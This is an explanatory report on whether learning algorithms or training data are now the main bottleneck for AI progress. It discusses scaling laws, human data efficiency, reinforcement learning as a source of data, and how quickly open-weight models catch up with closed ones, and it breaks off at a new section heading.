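# Is Algorithmic Progress or Training Data the Main Bottleneck for AI?

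## What the question means: data, algorithms and compute as limits

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers build one by training a neural network on a large collection of documents, and the network can then answer questions, write software and work through mathematical proofs. Developing a model takes three inputs. Data is the material the network learns from. Compute is the arithmetic needed to train and run it, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Algorithms are the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts it during training. For years models improved mainly because developers gave them more data and compute. Researchers disagree about whether that can continue and which input now limits progress, partly because they use "bottleneck" to mean different things.

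### How developers train a language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight or parameter. A large model has hundreds of billions of these weights, and their values encode what it has learned.

Training starts with pretraining. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. An optimizer then adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. The average error over these predictions is called the loss (or log-perplexity), and lower is better. The next token in the text is the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data, and pretraining can use trillions of tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for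 weeks or months.

The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it needs more training to become a good assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on a smaller set of good demonstrations. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries tasks, and training adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

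Most leading developers don't publish their training recipes, so the open ones are useful for a sense of scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pretrained its largest model, which has 375 billion weights, on 15.1 trillion tokens. The team next trained the model on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, in a stage called mid-training. It then used RL to make five specialist versions, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Finally, it merged their weights into one model and fine-tuned that model on demonstrations to fill the remaining gaps.

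The training data sets what there is to learn. Compute limits how many wethe network can have and how many tokens it can process, while the algorithm determines how much the network gets out of each token and operation. Compute also matters after training, because "reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to this extra compute during use.

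### The scaling law

For pretraining, at least, there is a formula for how much a shortage of one input costs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the final loss with a simple sum:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss after pretraining, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the error that comes from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the error that comes from learning on a limited sample of text. The researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from their results. The exponents α and β set how quickly the two errors shrink as N and D grow.

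The first published constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure and found a much better fit. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their fit, rounded, is L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.35 + 2085/D^0.37, with a wide margin of error on the 2085.

Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger network must be trained on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested what that trade-off implies by comparing Gopher, an existing large model, with Chinchilla, a new model a quarter of the size trained on more than four times as much text. Both took about the same amount of compute to train. The table's error terms and predicted losses come from putting each model's size and token count into the corrected formula.

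| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Error from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Error from limited data | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions | 60.0% | 67.6% |

A difference of 0.03 in loss matters more than it appears to, because most of the loss is E, which no amount of training removes. The smaller model also scored 7.6 points higher on the exam questions.

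Suppose a developer makes Chinchilla ten times larger but has no more text to train it on. The error from limited size falls from 0.08 to 0.04. The error from limited data stays at 0.08 however large the model gets, because that term does not depend on N. Extra weights let the network store finer patterns, but it has to learn those patterns from the text, and a pattern that appears only twice in the training set is hard to tell from a coincidence. Halving the error from limited data would take nearly seven times as many tokens.

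The constants hold for one family of networks, one training method and one kind of text, so they don't show that data must be the limit. A method that learned more from each token would have a smaller B or a larger β, and Hoffmann and colleagues urge researchers to look for methods with larger exponents. The formula gives the effect of a data shortage on loss for a given way of learning, but another way of learning might need less data.

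The corrected fit also implies that, for a fixed training budget, the loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per weight. Developers now deliberately use far more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule minimizes only the loss for a given training budget, whereas a small model with extra training is cheaper to run. The K2 Team trained its 7-billion-weight model on about 22 trillion tokens, or some 3,000 per weight. Demand for text has therefore grown faster than the rule alone would suggest.

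### Compute-equivalent gain

Better data and better algorithms have no natural common unit, so it is hard to say which helped more. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring every improvement by the compute it saves, which they called the compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, and it answers 60% of the questions on a test correctly. With a new technique and the same compute, a second model answers 70% correctly. Without the technique, the developer would have needed 5 × 10^24 FLOP to reach 70%. The compute-equivalent gain is 5 × 10^24 divided by 10^24, or 5. Researchers also describe this as a rise in "effective compute", because the developer gets the results that five times as much compute would have produced without the technique.

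The measure is rough because a figure such as "five times" applies only to a particular test and scale. Davidson and colleagues surveyed published techniques and found that the gain depends heavily on the test. The fine-tuning behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions, gave a gain of more than 3,900 times on following instructions and none on many other language tests. The gain can also change with the size of the training run. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, stresses in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that some innovations reduce the compute needed by a larger factor the more compute a developer uses.

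### What "bottleneck" can mean

People who ask about the bottleneck may want to know what contributed most to past progress, what would help most now if there were more of it, or what will eventually halt progress if nothing else changes. These questions are easy to confuse, and their answers can differ.

The main driver of progress and the bottleneck did differ around 2021. Until then, the leading models had improved mostly by getting bigger. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, Gopher 280 billion and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG 530 billion, yet all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. By the corrected formula, doubling Gopher's training text would have taken the same compute as doubling its size and lowered its loss nearly three times as much. Data was therefore the bottleneck, even though developers had plenty of text that they were not yet using.

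The situation may since have reversed. *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), a small-scale experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, attributes more of the efficiency gains from 2019 to 2025 to better data than to better model design. But most of the datasets in the experiment were successive selections from the same web crawl, and selecting again can only help so much. The experimenters point out that if text written by models cannot extend the supply, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, though they have no active reason to expect this. If it did stall, the next gains would have to come from learning more from the same text, which would take better algorithms. Someone can therefore believe that data produced most of the gains so far and, partly for that reason, that algorithms are now the limit.

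The AI researcher Beren Millidge comes close to holding both views. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he argues that better data explains much of the progress that forecasters had credited to algorithms. But he also notes how much effort it takes to produce this data, with companies paying experts to write examples for one skill after another, and he suspects that models that need this still lack some core ability to learn.

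Predictions that one shortage will halt progress call for caution, because something else usually changes. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example of 2025, when progress was slower than it would have been with more good web text, but new gains from RL kept up the overall pace. In the rest of this report, "bottleneck" means the input whose increase would now raise capabilities most. What drove past progress and what might stop it later are only evidence about which input that is.

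### Where data ends and algorithms begin

Comparing data with algorithms requires telling them apart, which is getting harder because developers increasingly use algorithms to make data. To filter web pages, for example, a team may train a separate model to predict which pages will most improve the main one. Synthetic data blurs the distinction further, because a model writes or rewrites the text itself. The K2 Team generated about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining and released both the text and the software that made it, since the text would be hard to reproduce without the software.

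In reinforcement learning (RL), data and algorithms are nearly inseparable. The model learns from its own attempts, so this training data does not exist until the algorithm runs, and the algorithm cannot run without tasks and a way to score the results. Millidge adds that RL became workable only once language models could complete some tasks unaided, because a model that never succeeds gets no signal to learn from. On that account, RL, the biggest recent advance in training methods, was partly an advance in data.

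The usual vocabulary makes it hard to separate algorithms from data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page groups algorithms, data quality and training techniques together and notes that people often call all three "algorithmic progress". Ho thinks this is probably a misnomer, and Millidge wants forecasters to count compute, algorithms and data separately.

From here on, this report follows Millidge's split between algorithms and data. *Algorithmic progress* covers the network's architecture, the optimizer and the training method. *Data* covers whatever the model trains on, regardless of its source. *Software progress* includes both, and covers everything that reduces the compute needed for a given capability. As a rough test, an improvement counts as data if it comes from changing what the model trains on while keeping the training program the same. By this test, filtered text, synthetic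 text and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, all count as data. In RL, the tasks, simulated environments and scoring checks are data, while the rule that turns scores into weight changes is an algorithm.

The line between data and algorithms is somewhat arbitrary. Synthetic data could reasonably be counted under algorithms, because better text comes from better generators, and much of the credit for recent progress would then shift from data to algorithms. People who disagree about how much "data" contributed sometimes disagree only about where to draw this line.

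### Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage

"Running out of data" is ambiguous too. Forethought distinguishes three kinds of shortage, a breakdown it credits to Herbie Bradley. A shortage of *quantity* means that the developer needs more of what it already has, such as Wikipedia-style articles. A shortage of *quality* means that the existing data covers the right skill but shows it done poorly. For example, a model may have seen many sloppy solutions to hard mathematics problems but few careful, step-by-step ones by experts. A shortage of *coverage* means that the skill is missing from the data altogether. The web contains many finished financial spreadsheets, for instance, but hardly any record of an analyst building one, including the false starts and corrections.

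The scaling law covers only the quantity of data, because D counts all tokens equally. This matters when people cite it as evidence that data is or isn't running out. Filtering improves quality by discarding data, but it can't improve coverage by recovering steps that nobody wrote down. Somebody has to record those steps or build an environment in which a model can find them by trial and error. A better learning algorithm might ease the limits on quantity, quality and coverage at once. Forethought expects AI systems to eventually design a learner that needs no more examples of a job than a person does and can learn from equally messy ones. If that is feasible, today's apparent data shortage is just as much a weakness in the algorithm.

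### The three positions

People who see algorithms as the main bottleneck argue that current methods cannot make a model hold beliefs, notice when they conflict and revise them, no matter how much text developers train it on. They conclude that a new way of learning would now improve AI more than anything else.

People who see data as the main bottleneck argue that better and more closely targeted training data produced most of the gains that people credit to algorithms, and that training models on data they have not yet seen is still the surest way to improve them.

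OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes AI development as a process in which a developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on a large body of data and then draws out its abilities with techniques such as RL. The scaling position starts from this description and holds that continuing the process, with steady refinements, will be enough.

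## The case that the learning algorithm is now the limit

The argument that algorithms are the bottleneck has come out in pieces, in interviews and essays by several well-known researchers. In order, the pieces are:

1. Human-written text is finite, and developers have already used most of it.
2. People become competent on far less data than language models need, so a much better learner is possible.
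3. People hold beliefs, notice when these conflict and revise them.
4. A system that did the same could learn from its own contradictions, much as AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess and Go from games against itself.
5. Further progress therefore depends on building such a learner.

In this argument, a belief is a state in a model that represents how things are and guides its answers to different questions. For example, a model that believes Lisbon is in Portugal should also get the city's currency and time zone right. Using the word "belief" does not imply that the model is conscious.

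Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs the startup Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has argued for the first two premises. The idea of learning from contradictions comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, also thinks AI needs new ideas, but he wants models to correct themselves against the physical world. None of the three argues for the whole list, and they disagree on some points.

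### Running out of text

In December 2024, Sutskever told the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that pretraining "will unquestionably end", according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. He argued that compute keeps growing while data does not, because there is only one internet. He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said the industry had reached "peak data". The Decoder pointed out that data, unlike oil, can be copied, so the limit is probably how much knowledge a system can extract from it. This supports the case for algorithms, because the text is still there after a training run and a better algorithm could learn more from it.

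A shortage of text doesn't by itself show that the algorithm has to change. In the same talk, Sutskever named agents and synthetic data as possible next steps. He put more weight on new ideas in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Ilya Sutskever*. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies could get predictable gains from more data and compute. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and concluded that the field was back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

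He thinks researchers are now limited by a shortage of ideas, not by the compute needed to test them. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used at most 64 processors of the kind available in 2017.

Outsiders can't yet judge Sutskever's own idea, because he has kept it secret. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reported in July that Nvidia had invested in SSI after a rare look at its research, which Sutskever described as worth scaling. The investment is weak evidence that SSI has something to scale, since Nvidia also gains a customer for its chips. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* repeated speculation that SSI's first model updates its weights while it reads.

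### How much data a person needs

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel estimates how much more data models learn from than people do. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference. That is toward the top of his range, since 10 trillion tokens would be 50,000 times as much as a person gets and 200 trillion would be a million times. He finds similar gaps outside language. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and even if all 16 earlier years count as practice, companies building self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times more data.

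The comparison is not quite fair, because the model learns much more than any person, including a hundred languages and most of medicine. Sutskever grants that a 15-year-old knows far less than a model, but he thinks the teenager's knowledge is deeper. Patel also makes a narrower, more telling comparison. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language. A pretrained model has already learned from far broader material, yet developers still pay hundreds of experts to write examples and grading criteria for each new skill.

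Others object that evolution did most of the learning in advance, so a newborn is more like a pretrained model than an untrained one. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to store the equivalent of trained weights. It holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for the learning process, and that people learn the rest during their lives. If so, the objection supports the algorithmic view, because people inherit a better learning algorithm.

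Sutskever answers the same objection differently. He accepts that evolution may explain why people see and move so well, since their ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years. He remembers that at five, after seeing very little of the world, he could already recognize cars well enough to drive. But our ancestors didn't need to write software or do algebra. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, he argues, they probably have a better general way of learning. This is the stronger reply because it doesn't depend on how much information a genome can hold.

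One objection is that a child also sees, hears and touches things, so words are only a small part of what it learns from. Patel estimates that counting all of this would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which still leaves a gap of roughly a thousandfold. He adds that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, so the extra data can't be what makes people smart. This second reply is weaker, because a blind child still hears and handles objects and a deaf child still sees them, so these cases show only that no single sense is essential. In Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview from the time of GPT-4, Hinton expected a model that could also see and pick things up to need less language.

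Larger networks need less text to reach the same loss, and the brain has about 100 trillion connections, while Patel estimates that a frontier model has roughly 5 trillion weights. Patel uses the scaling law to argue that a model 20 times larger would still not learn as efficiently as a person. Chinchilla's errors from limited size and from limited data are each about 0.08. In an infinitely large network, the first error would disappear, so the second could double without changing the loss. The developer could then use about seven times less text according to the corrected formula, or about ten times less with the original constants, which Patel uses.

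Neither figure comes close to closing the gap. However, Patel assumes a model with the best balance of weights and tokens for its training budget. The K2 Team's 7-billion-weight model was trained on 22 trillion tokens, far more than that balance calls for. For this model, the same calculation implies that an infinitely large network would reach the same loss with about 80 billion tokens, a saving of 250 to 300 times. That is still about 400 times what a person takes in, and the formula may not hold so far from the models that researchers fitted it to. But the result suggests that part of the million-fold gap exists because developers want models that are cheap to run.

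### Hinton's argument from contradictions

On what a much better learner might do differently, Hinton starts with the history of Go programs. Early versions of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned by imitating expert moves. That kept them from getting much better than the experts, and the supply of expert games ran out. Later versions generated as much training data as they could use by playing against themselves.

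The method works because a program can check its own estimates by looking ahead. Part of the network estimates who is winning from the current board. The program then plays out possible continuations to get a more accurate estimate, and training moves the network's initial estimate toward that result. Better initial estimates make the next lookahead more accurate, and the cycle repeats.

Hinton thinks language models are still at the stage of imitating experts, since they learn to predict what people wrote. In the Sana interview, he proposed that reasoning could serve as lookahead. A model can answer immediately or reason step by step, and when the two answers differ, training could correct the immediate one.

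By 2026 Hinton had extended the idea from single answers to everything a model believes. In an interview on the podcast StarTalk (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026), he described a model that reasons from several of its beliefs to a conclusion and finds that it believes the opposite. It then has to change the conclusion, one of the premises or the way it reasons. He said such a model needs no more external data. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a more cautious version from May, in which language models could become "hugely smarter without a lot more data". Hinton added that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agrees with him.

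Suppose a model has learned three claims, possibly from different documents: a bridge opened in 1932, its architect died in 1930, and the architect gave a speech at the opening. Next-token prediction never requires the model to compare these claims. A model that did compare them would learn, without any new text, that they can't all be true.

Hinton has argued this but has not backed it with results. He did say he believes Google's Gemini models are already starting to work this way. If he is right, the missing piece may be a further training step for existing models, and his view is closer to the scaling view than it first appears.

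### Where Sutskever and LeCun disagree with him

Sutskever's main complaint about current models is that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He told Patel that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every available problem and then generate more. He thinks some principle of machine learning would fix this and says he has views on what it is, but he declined to discuss them.

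He is also less convinced than Hinton by the comparison with games. Self-play interested him because it uses compute in place of data, but he considers it too narrow, because agents that compete with each other get better at negotiation, conflict and strategy and little else. He does see a use for related methods in which one model checks another's work for mistakes. These are fairly close to what Hinton wants, except that the criticism comes from a second model.

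LeCun rejects more of the present approach. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes three limits of language models. They learn to predict every detail of their input, which works for text but not for video, where most details are unpredictable. They lack a world model, which would let them plan by predicting how an action would change the world. And developers have to keep paying experts to cover more kinds of questions, though the list never ends. He says that scale won't overcome these limits and that doing so will take a few conceptual breakthroughs.

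Hinton and LeCun disagree most directly about where corrections should come from. Hinton's model would reason over beliefs expressed in language and look for conflicts among them. LeCun thinks the reasoning should not happen in language at all, and his learner corrects itself when a prediction about the world fails. He gives the example of infants learning that unsupported objects fall. Most six-month-olds don't know this. Around eight months, they throw toy after toy from their high chairs and watch them land. By ten months they have learned that objects fall, so a floating helium balloon fascinates them.

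Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is closer to LeCun on this point. He and Khurram Javed want agents that learn continually from their own experience, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. But Sutskever named synthetic data as a possible next step in his 2024 talk. These researchers agree that a new learning algorithm is needed, but they would build quite different ones.

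### Other explanations for human efficiency

According to the algorithmic argument, people learn efficiently because they revise their beliefs. None of these researchers has evidence for that explanation, and several offer others.

Sutskever suggests that people learn well partly because they have a built-in sense of how they are doing. In reinforcement learning this is called a value function, and it lets a learner notice a mistake before the task is over. A teenager who is driving badly knows it at once, without a score from an instructor. Sutskever suspects that emotions are part of this system. He recalls reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever also allows that a single neuron may do more computation than researchers assume, in which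 case matching the brain would take more hardware as well as better ideas.

Hinton has another explanation, which compares the number of connections with the amount of experience. A person has about 100 trillion connections and lives for two or three billion seconds, or more than 30,000 connections for every second of life. A language model has perhaps a hundredth as many connections and thousands of times more experience. The brain therefore has to learn as much as possible from each experience, whereas the model has to fit a lot of experience into few connections. Backpropagation, which calculates how the optimizer should change each weight, is very good at fitting a lot of experience into few connections. Hinton takes this as one reason to think the brain learns by some other rule. According to the software company Workday, he also thinks models lack fast weights, which are connections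 that change during use and store recent events.

Young children are also a problem for the claim. Hinton remarks in The Singju Post's transcript that people can't really reason until they are teenagers. But they learn to speak many years earlier, from a tiny fraction of the words a model needs, so they can't be doing it by deliberately reasoning about which of their beliefs conflict. The infant with the balloon does seem to revise a belief without using words, so it could still be true, more broadly, that people learn efficiently because they form expectations and correct them when surprised. But the surprise comes from outside the learner, so this supports LeCun's kind of learner better than Hinton's.

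Belief revision could still help AI even if it plays a small part in how children learn. But the points above mean we can't use the million-fold gap to estimate how much it would help.

### Consistent beliefs can be false

A contradiction shows that at least one statement is wrong, but not which one. In the bridge example, the model could restore consistency by changing the opening date to 1929, changing the architect's death to 1935, or rejecting the claim about the speech. Three statements that can each be true or false allow eight combinations, and the contradiction rules out only one. Beliefs can also be consistent and still false, as in a well-constructed conspiracy theory. If the model had started with 1935 as the year of the architect's death, it would have found no conflict, even if that date was wrong.

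AlphaZero didn't have this problem, because the rules of the game determine who won. A program that misjudges a position will lose games, and training on those losses corrects the error. Hinton is aware of how much such an external check matters. He studied philosophy and came away dissatisfied because philosophers, unlike physicists, can't settle a disagreement with an experiment. A model that only compared its beliefs with each other would also lack an outside test of which ones were right.

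One reply is that true beliefs support each other and errors usually don't. Hinton described an old experiment in which he trained a network to recognize handwritten digits after making half the labels wrong. The network's error rate was still 5% or less. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine digits, half of the images of a 4 were labeled 4 and only about 6% were labeled as each of the other digits, so the correct label stood out. A model whose errors are scattered in the same way could find many of them by checking which beliefs fit badly with the rest. The method fails when the errors are consistent with each other. If Hinton had labeled most of the 4s as 9s, the network would have learned to call them 9s, and a misconception repeated on thousands of web pages is the same kind of error.

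The better reply is that outside checks can anchor the whole set of beliefs. LeCun notes that a computer can run a program or check a mathematical proof, so a system can grade its own work in those fields. Hinton makes the same point about mathematics, where a model can propose conjectures, test them and learn from the failures. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton was delighted that, on the day he spoke, an AI had proved a conjecture of Paul Erdős using a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply.

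Anchoring can also work when a model can check only some of its beliefs. If it looks up the two dates in the bridge example and finds that both are right, it can conclude that the architect gave no speech, even if no source mentions one. It can use each checked fact to correct other beliefs that depend on it. The most defensible form of Hinton's idea is probably that consistency reduces the amount of outside information a learner needs.

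This claim is weaker than the claim that a model can learn with no external data. Tests and simulated environments count as data, and someone has to build them. They are easy to build for mathematics and programming, but checking a medical belief can take a clinical trial. Reasoning also can't supply a fact that the model's existing beliefs don't imply. For example, a model that had never read about a particular company could have perfectly consistent beliefs and still not know what the company sells.

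### Does further progress depend on a better learner?

Even if a better learner is possible, developers may be able to achieve a lot without one. Patel makes this point, though he strongly presses the comparison with people. It would never be worth training a person who had to read every public program on the internet to become a competent developer. But a model can do that reading once and use what it learned in billions of sessions, so inefficient training can still be profitable. He expects this to work for common office tasks, which developers can prepare a model for in advance. It works less well for jobs that involve unfamiliar problems every day. Sutskever similarly expects the current approach to earn its developers enormous revenue, even though he thinks it will eventually stall.

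Experts have also underestimated scale before, and Hinton was one of them. Sutskever, then his student, kept saying that bigger networks would work better, and Hinton thought this was "a bit of a copout". Hinton later told Sana that Sutskever had been basically right. He said that new ideas such as the transformer helped a lot, but that the scale of data and computation mattered more.

The claim that progress depends on a new learning algorithm is therefore too strong. For algorithms to be the bottleneck, a better one only has to raise capabilities more than better data or more compute would. Human learning is good evidence that a better algorithm could bring a large gain, but it doesn't show that the gain would be larger than the alternatives, because that also depends on how much developers can still get from data.

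## The case that data is still the limit

People who see data as the bottleneck first point to the gains that better data has already produced. In August 2025, Beren Millidge compared Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. He wrote that their architectures and training setups are practically identical, yet Qwen3 is far more capable. He thinks matching Qwen3 with Llama 2's kind of data would take many orders of magnitude more compute, even if the supply of that data were unlimited.

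Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions, which teach the skills that people test. Millidge compares Llama 2 to a child who grew up in the jungle and Qwen3 to a child whose parents prepared it for a particular exam from birth. The second child will do much better on the exam even if both are equally bright. He adds that Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures that. Part of the gap between the models' test scores therefore depends on what people choose to test.

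Developers usually change the data and the scale at the same time, so gains from the data can be mistaken for gains from scale. As far as Millidge knows, nobody has released a GPT-4-sized model trained on the kind of data used for GPT-3, and he expects such a model would be much worse than GPT-4.

His own comparison has a similar problem. Qwen3's dataset is larger as well as better, so Qwen3 also took more compute to train than a Llama 2 model of the same size. Millidge had no measurements, but he proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with equal compute. *pretraining progress is mostly data* later reported a small version of this experiment, in which data gave a 12-fold gain and model design a 3.7-fold gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* credits Millidge with the best argument for data, but points out that some estimates of software progress still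 show very fast gains even though they try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

### Each breakthrough opened a new source of data

In *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (Freethink, 2025), the AI researcher Jack Morris lists four breakthroughs that led to today's models and argues that each let developers train models on a new source of data.

| Breakthrough | Year | Source of data |
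|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, a deep neural network that recognizes images | 2012 | ImageNet, a large database of labeled images |
| The transformer | 2017 | Text from the whole web |
| RL from human feedback, as in InstructGPT | 2022 | People's judgments of which answers are good |
| Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 | 2024 | Verifiers, such as calculators and compilers, that can check an answer |

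Morris thinks the methods were mostly old. He traces the pretraining objective to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s and today's kind of RL to 1992. He suggests that if nobody had invented the transformer, another design would have learned from the web instead. As evidence, he describes researchers who spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a different type of network, until it performed about as well as the transformer BERT on the same data. He concludes that a dataset limits how much any model can learn from it.

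A tie between two designs is weak evidence for such a limit, since a third design might beat both. People learn to use language from far less text than either model needed. The timing of the breakthroughs also counts against Morris's argument. The web was more than 20 years old when the transformer appeared, and programmers had used compilers for decades before o1. The data was available before each breakthrough, but nobody had a good way to learn from it, so the algorithm was arguably the bottleneck.

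Morris has a good reply in the case of o1. RL became workable only after training on web text had produced models that could already solve some tasks, so one source of data made the next one usable.

Morris suggests video or robots as the next source of data. Users upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and video shows physical events that text rarely describes. But he expects developers to use it only once models are efficient enough or computers powerful enough, so even on his account, more video would not help much before then.

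### Reinforcement learning as a way of making data

Dwarkesh Patel regards RL as a way of producing data, though it looks like the clearest case of algorithmic progress. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he describes developers using compute to generate many attempts at a task, picking out the good ones with a verifier and training the model to predict them. The model learns from its own successful attempts much as it learned from web pages.

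For the simplest form of RL, this description is exact. Suppose an attempt scores 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. On average, training then moves the weights in this direction:

average over attempts of (score × ∇ log p(attempt))

Here p(attempt) is the probability the model gives the attempt, and ∇ log p(attempt) is the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest. A failed attempt contributes nothing because its score is zero. A successful one contributes the same adjustment that pretraining would make if the attempt were a document in the training text. The methods developers use go a little further. For example, GRPO, an RL method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares attempts at the same task and also makes the worse ones less likely.

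By the same formula, a model that solves a task once in a thousand tries on average has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. If it solves the task only once in a million tries, its chance in a thousand attempts is 0.1%, and almost all the compute is wasted.

Expert demonstrations can raise a model's chance of success enough for RL to train it further. Patel argues that this is why developers want demonstrations in every field, including very narrow ones. Data companies advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings.

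RL therefore still depends on data that people have to supply, but the number of demonstrations it needs also depends on the algorithm. A learner with the sort of value function Sutskever describes could detect that a failed attempt had started well and learn from the good part. It could start from a lower chance of success, and would need fewer experts to provide demonstrations.

### How quickly open models catch up

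Patel also points to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. He argues that competitors would find it harder to catch up if secret training tricks drove progress. Data is easier to copy, because a competitor can ask a leading model questions and train on the answers.

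Other measurements also show a short lag, although it varies by field. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

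Algorithms spread quickly too, which is a problem for Patel's inference. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a leading developer makes an advance and others reverse-engineer it, partly through distillation. It found that open models took about half as long to catch up in each new era. They took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the era of agents.

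Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives examples of methods spreading without much public information. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Methods also spread because researchers talk to each other and change jobs, and because simply knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it.

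Copying a model's outputs does help. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it reduces the compute needed several-fold, though probably less than tenfold, and finds that the saving depends on the skill. DeepSeek's R1 scored 97.3% on a mathematics test and 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science. A much smaller model trained on R1's answers scored 92.8% in mathematics but only 49.1% in science.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks distillation matters less than it used to. In *How distillation is used today* (Lambert, 2026), he explains that developers use it mainly in early fine-tuning, to give a model its first examples of reasoning or of a new subject. The long process of filtering, further fine-tuning and RL that follows accounts for a growing share of the model's final performance. He also says the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

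If Lambert is right, Chinese developers must be getting much of their progress some other way. *Open models recap*, by Lambert and Florian Brand, suggests lower costs, small teams that concentrate on one model, and more chips than before. When the two visited China in April 2026, Lambert was surprised by how little outside data the developers seemed to use, though Brand is wary of taking what they were told at face value. If Lambert's impression was accurate, it doesn't fit well with the idea that every skill requires hundreds of paid experts. Distillation could partly explain the low use of outside data, since copied answers can contain an expert's knowledge without anyone hiring the expert again.

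Cutting off distillation would be a good test, and something close to that is now happening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had strengthened its defenses against distillation and that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months. But the United States tightened Chinese companies' access to rented chips at about the same time. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell whether the loss of data or of compute caused it.

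The short lag is good evidence that leading developers don't depend on algorithms nobody else can work out. It is weaker evidence on whether algorithms limit the whole field, because comparing companies shows only how they differ. If they all use the same inefficient way of learning, it limits them all without creating a gap between them.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

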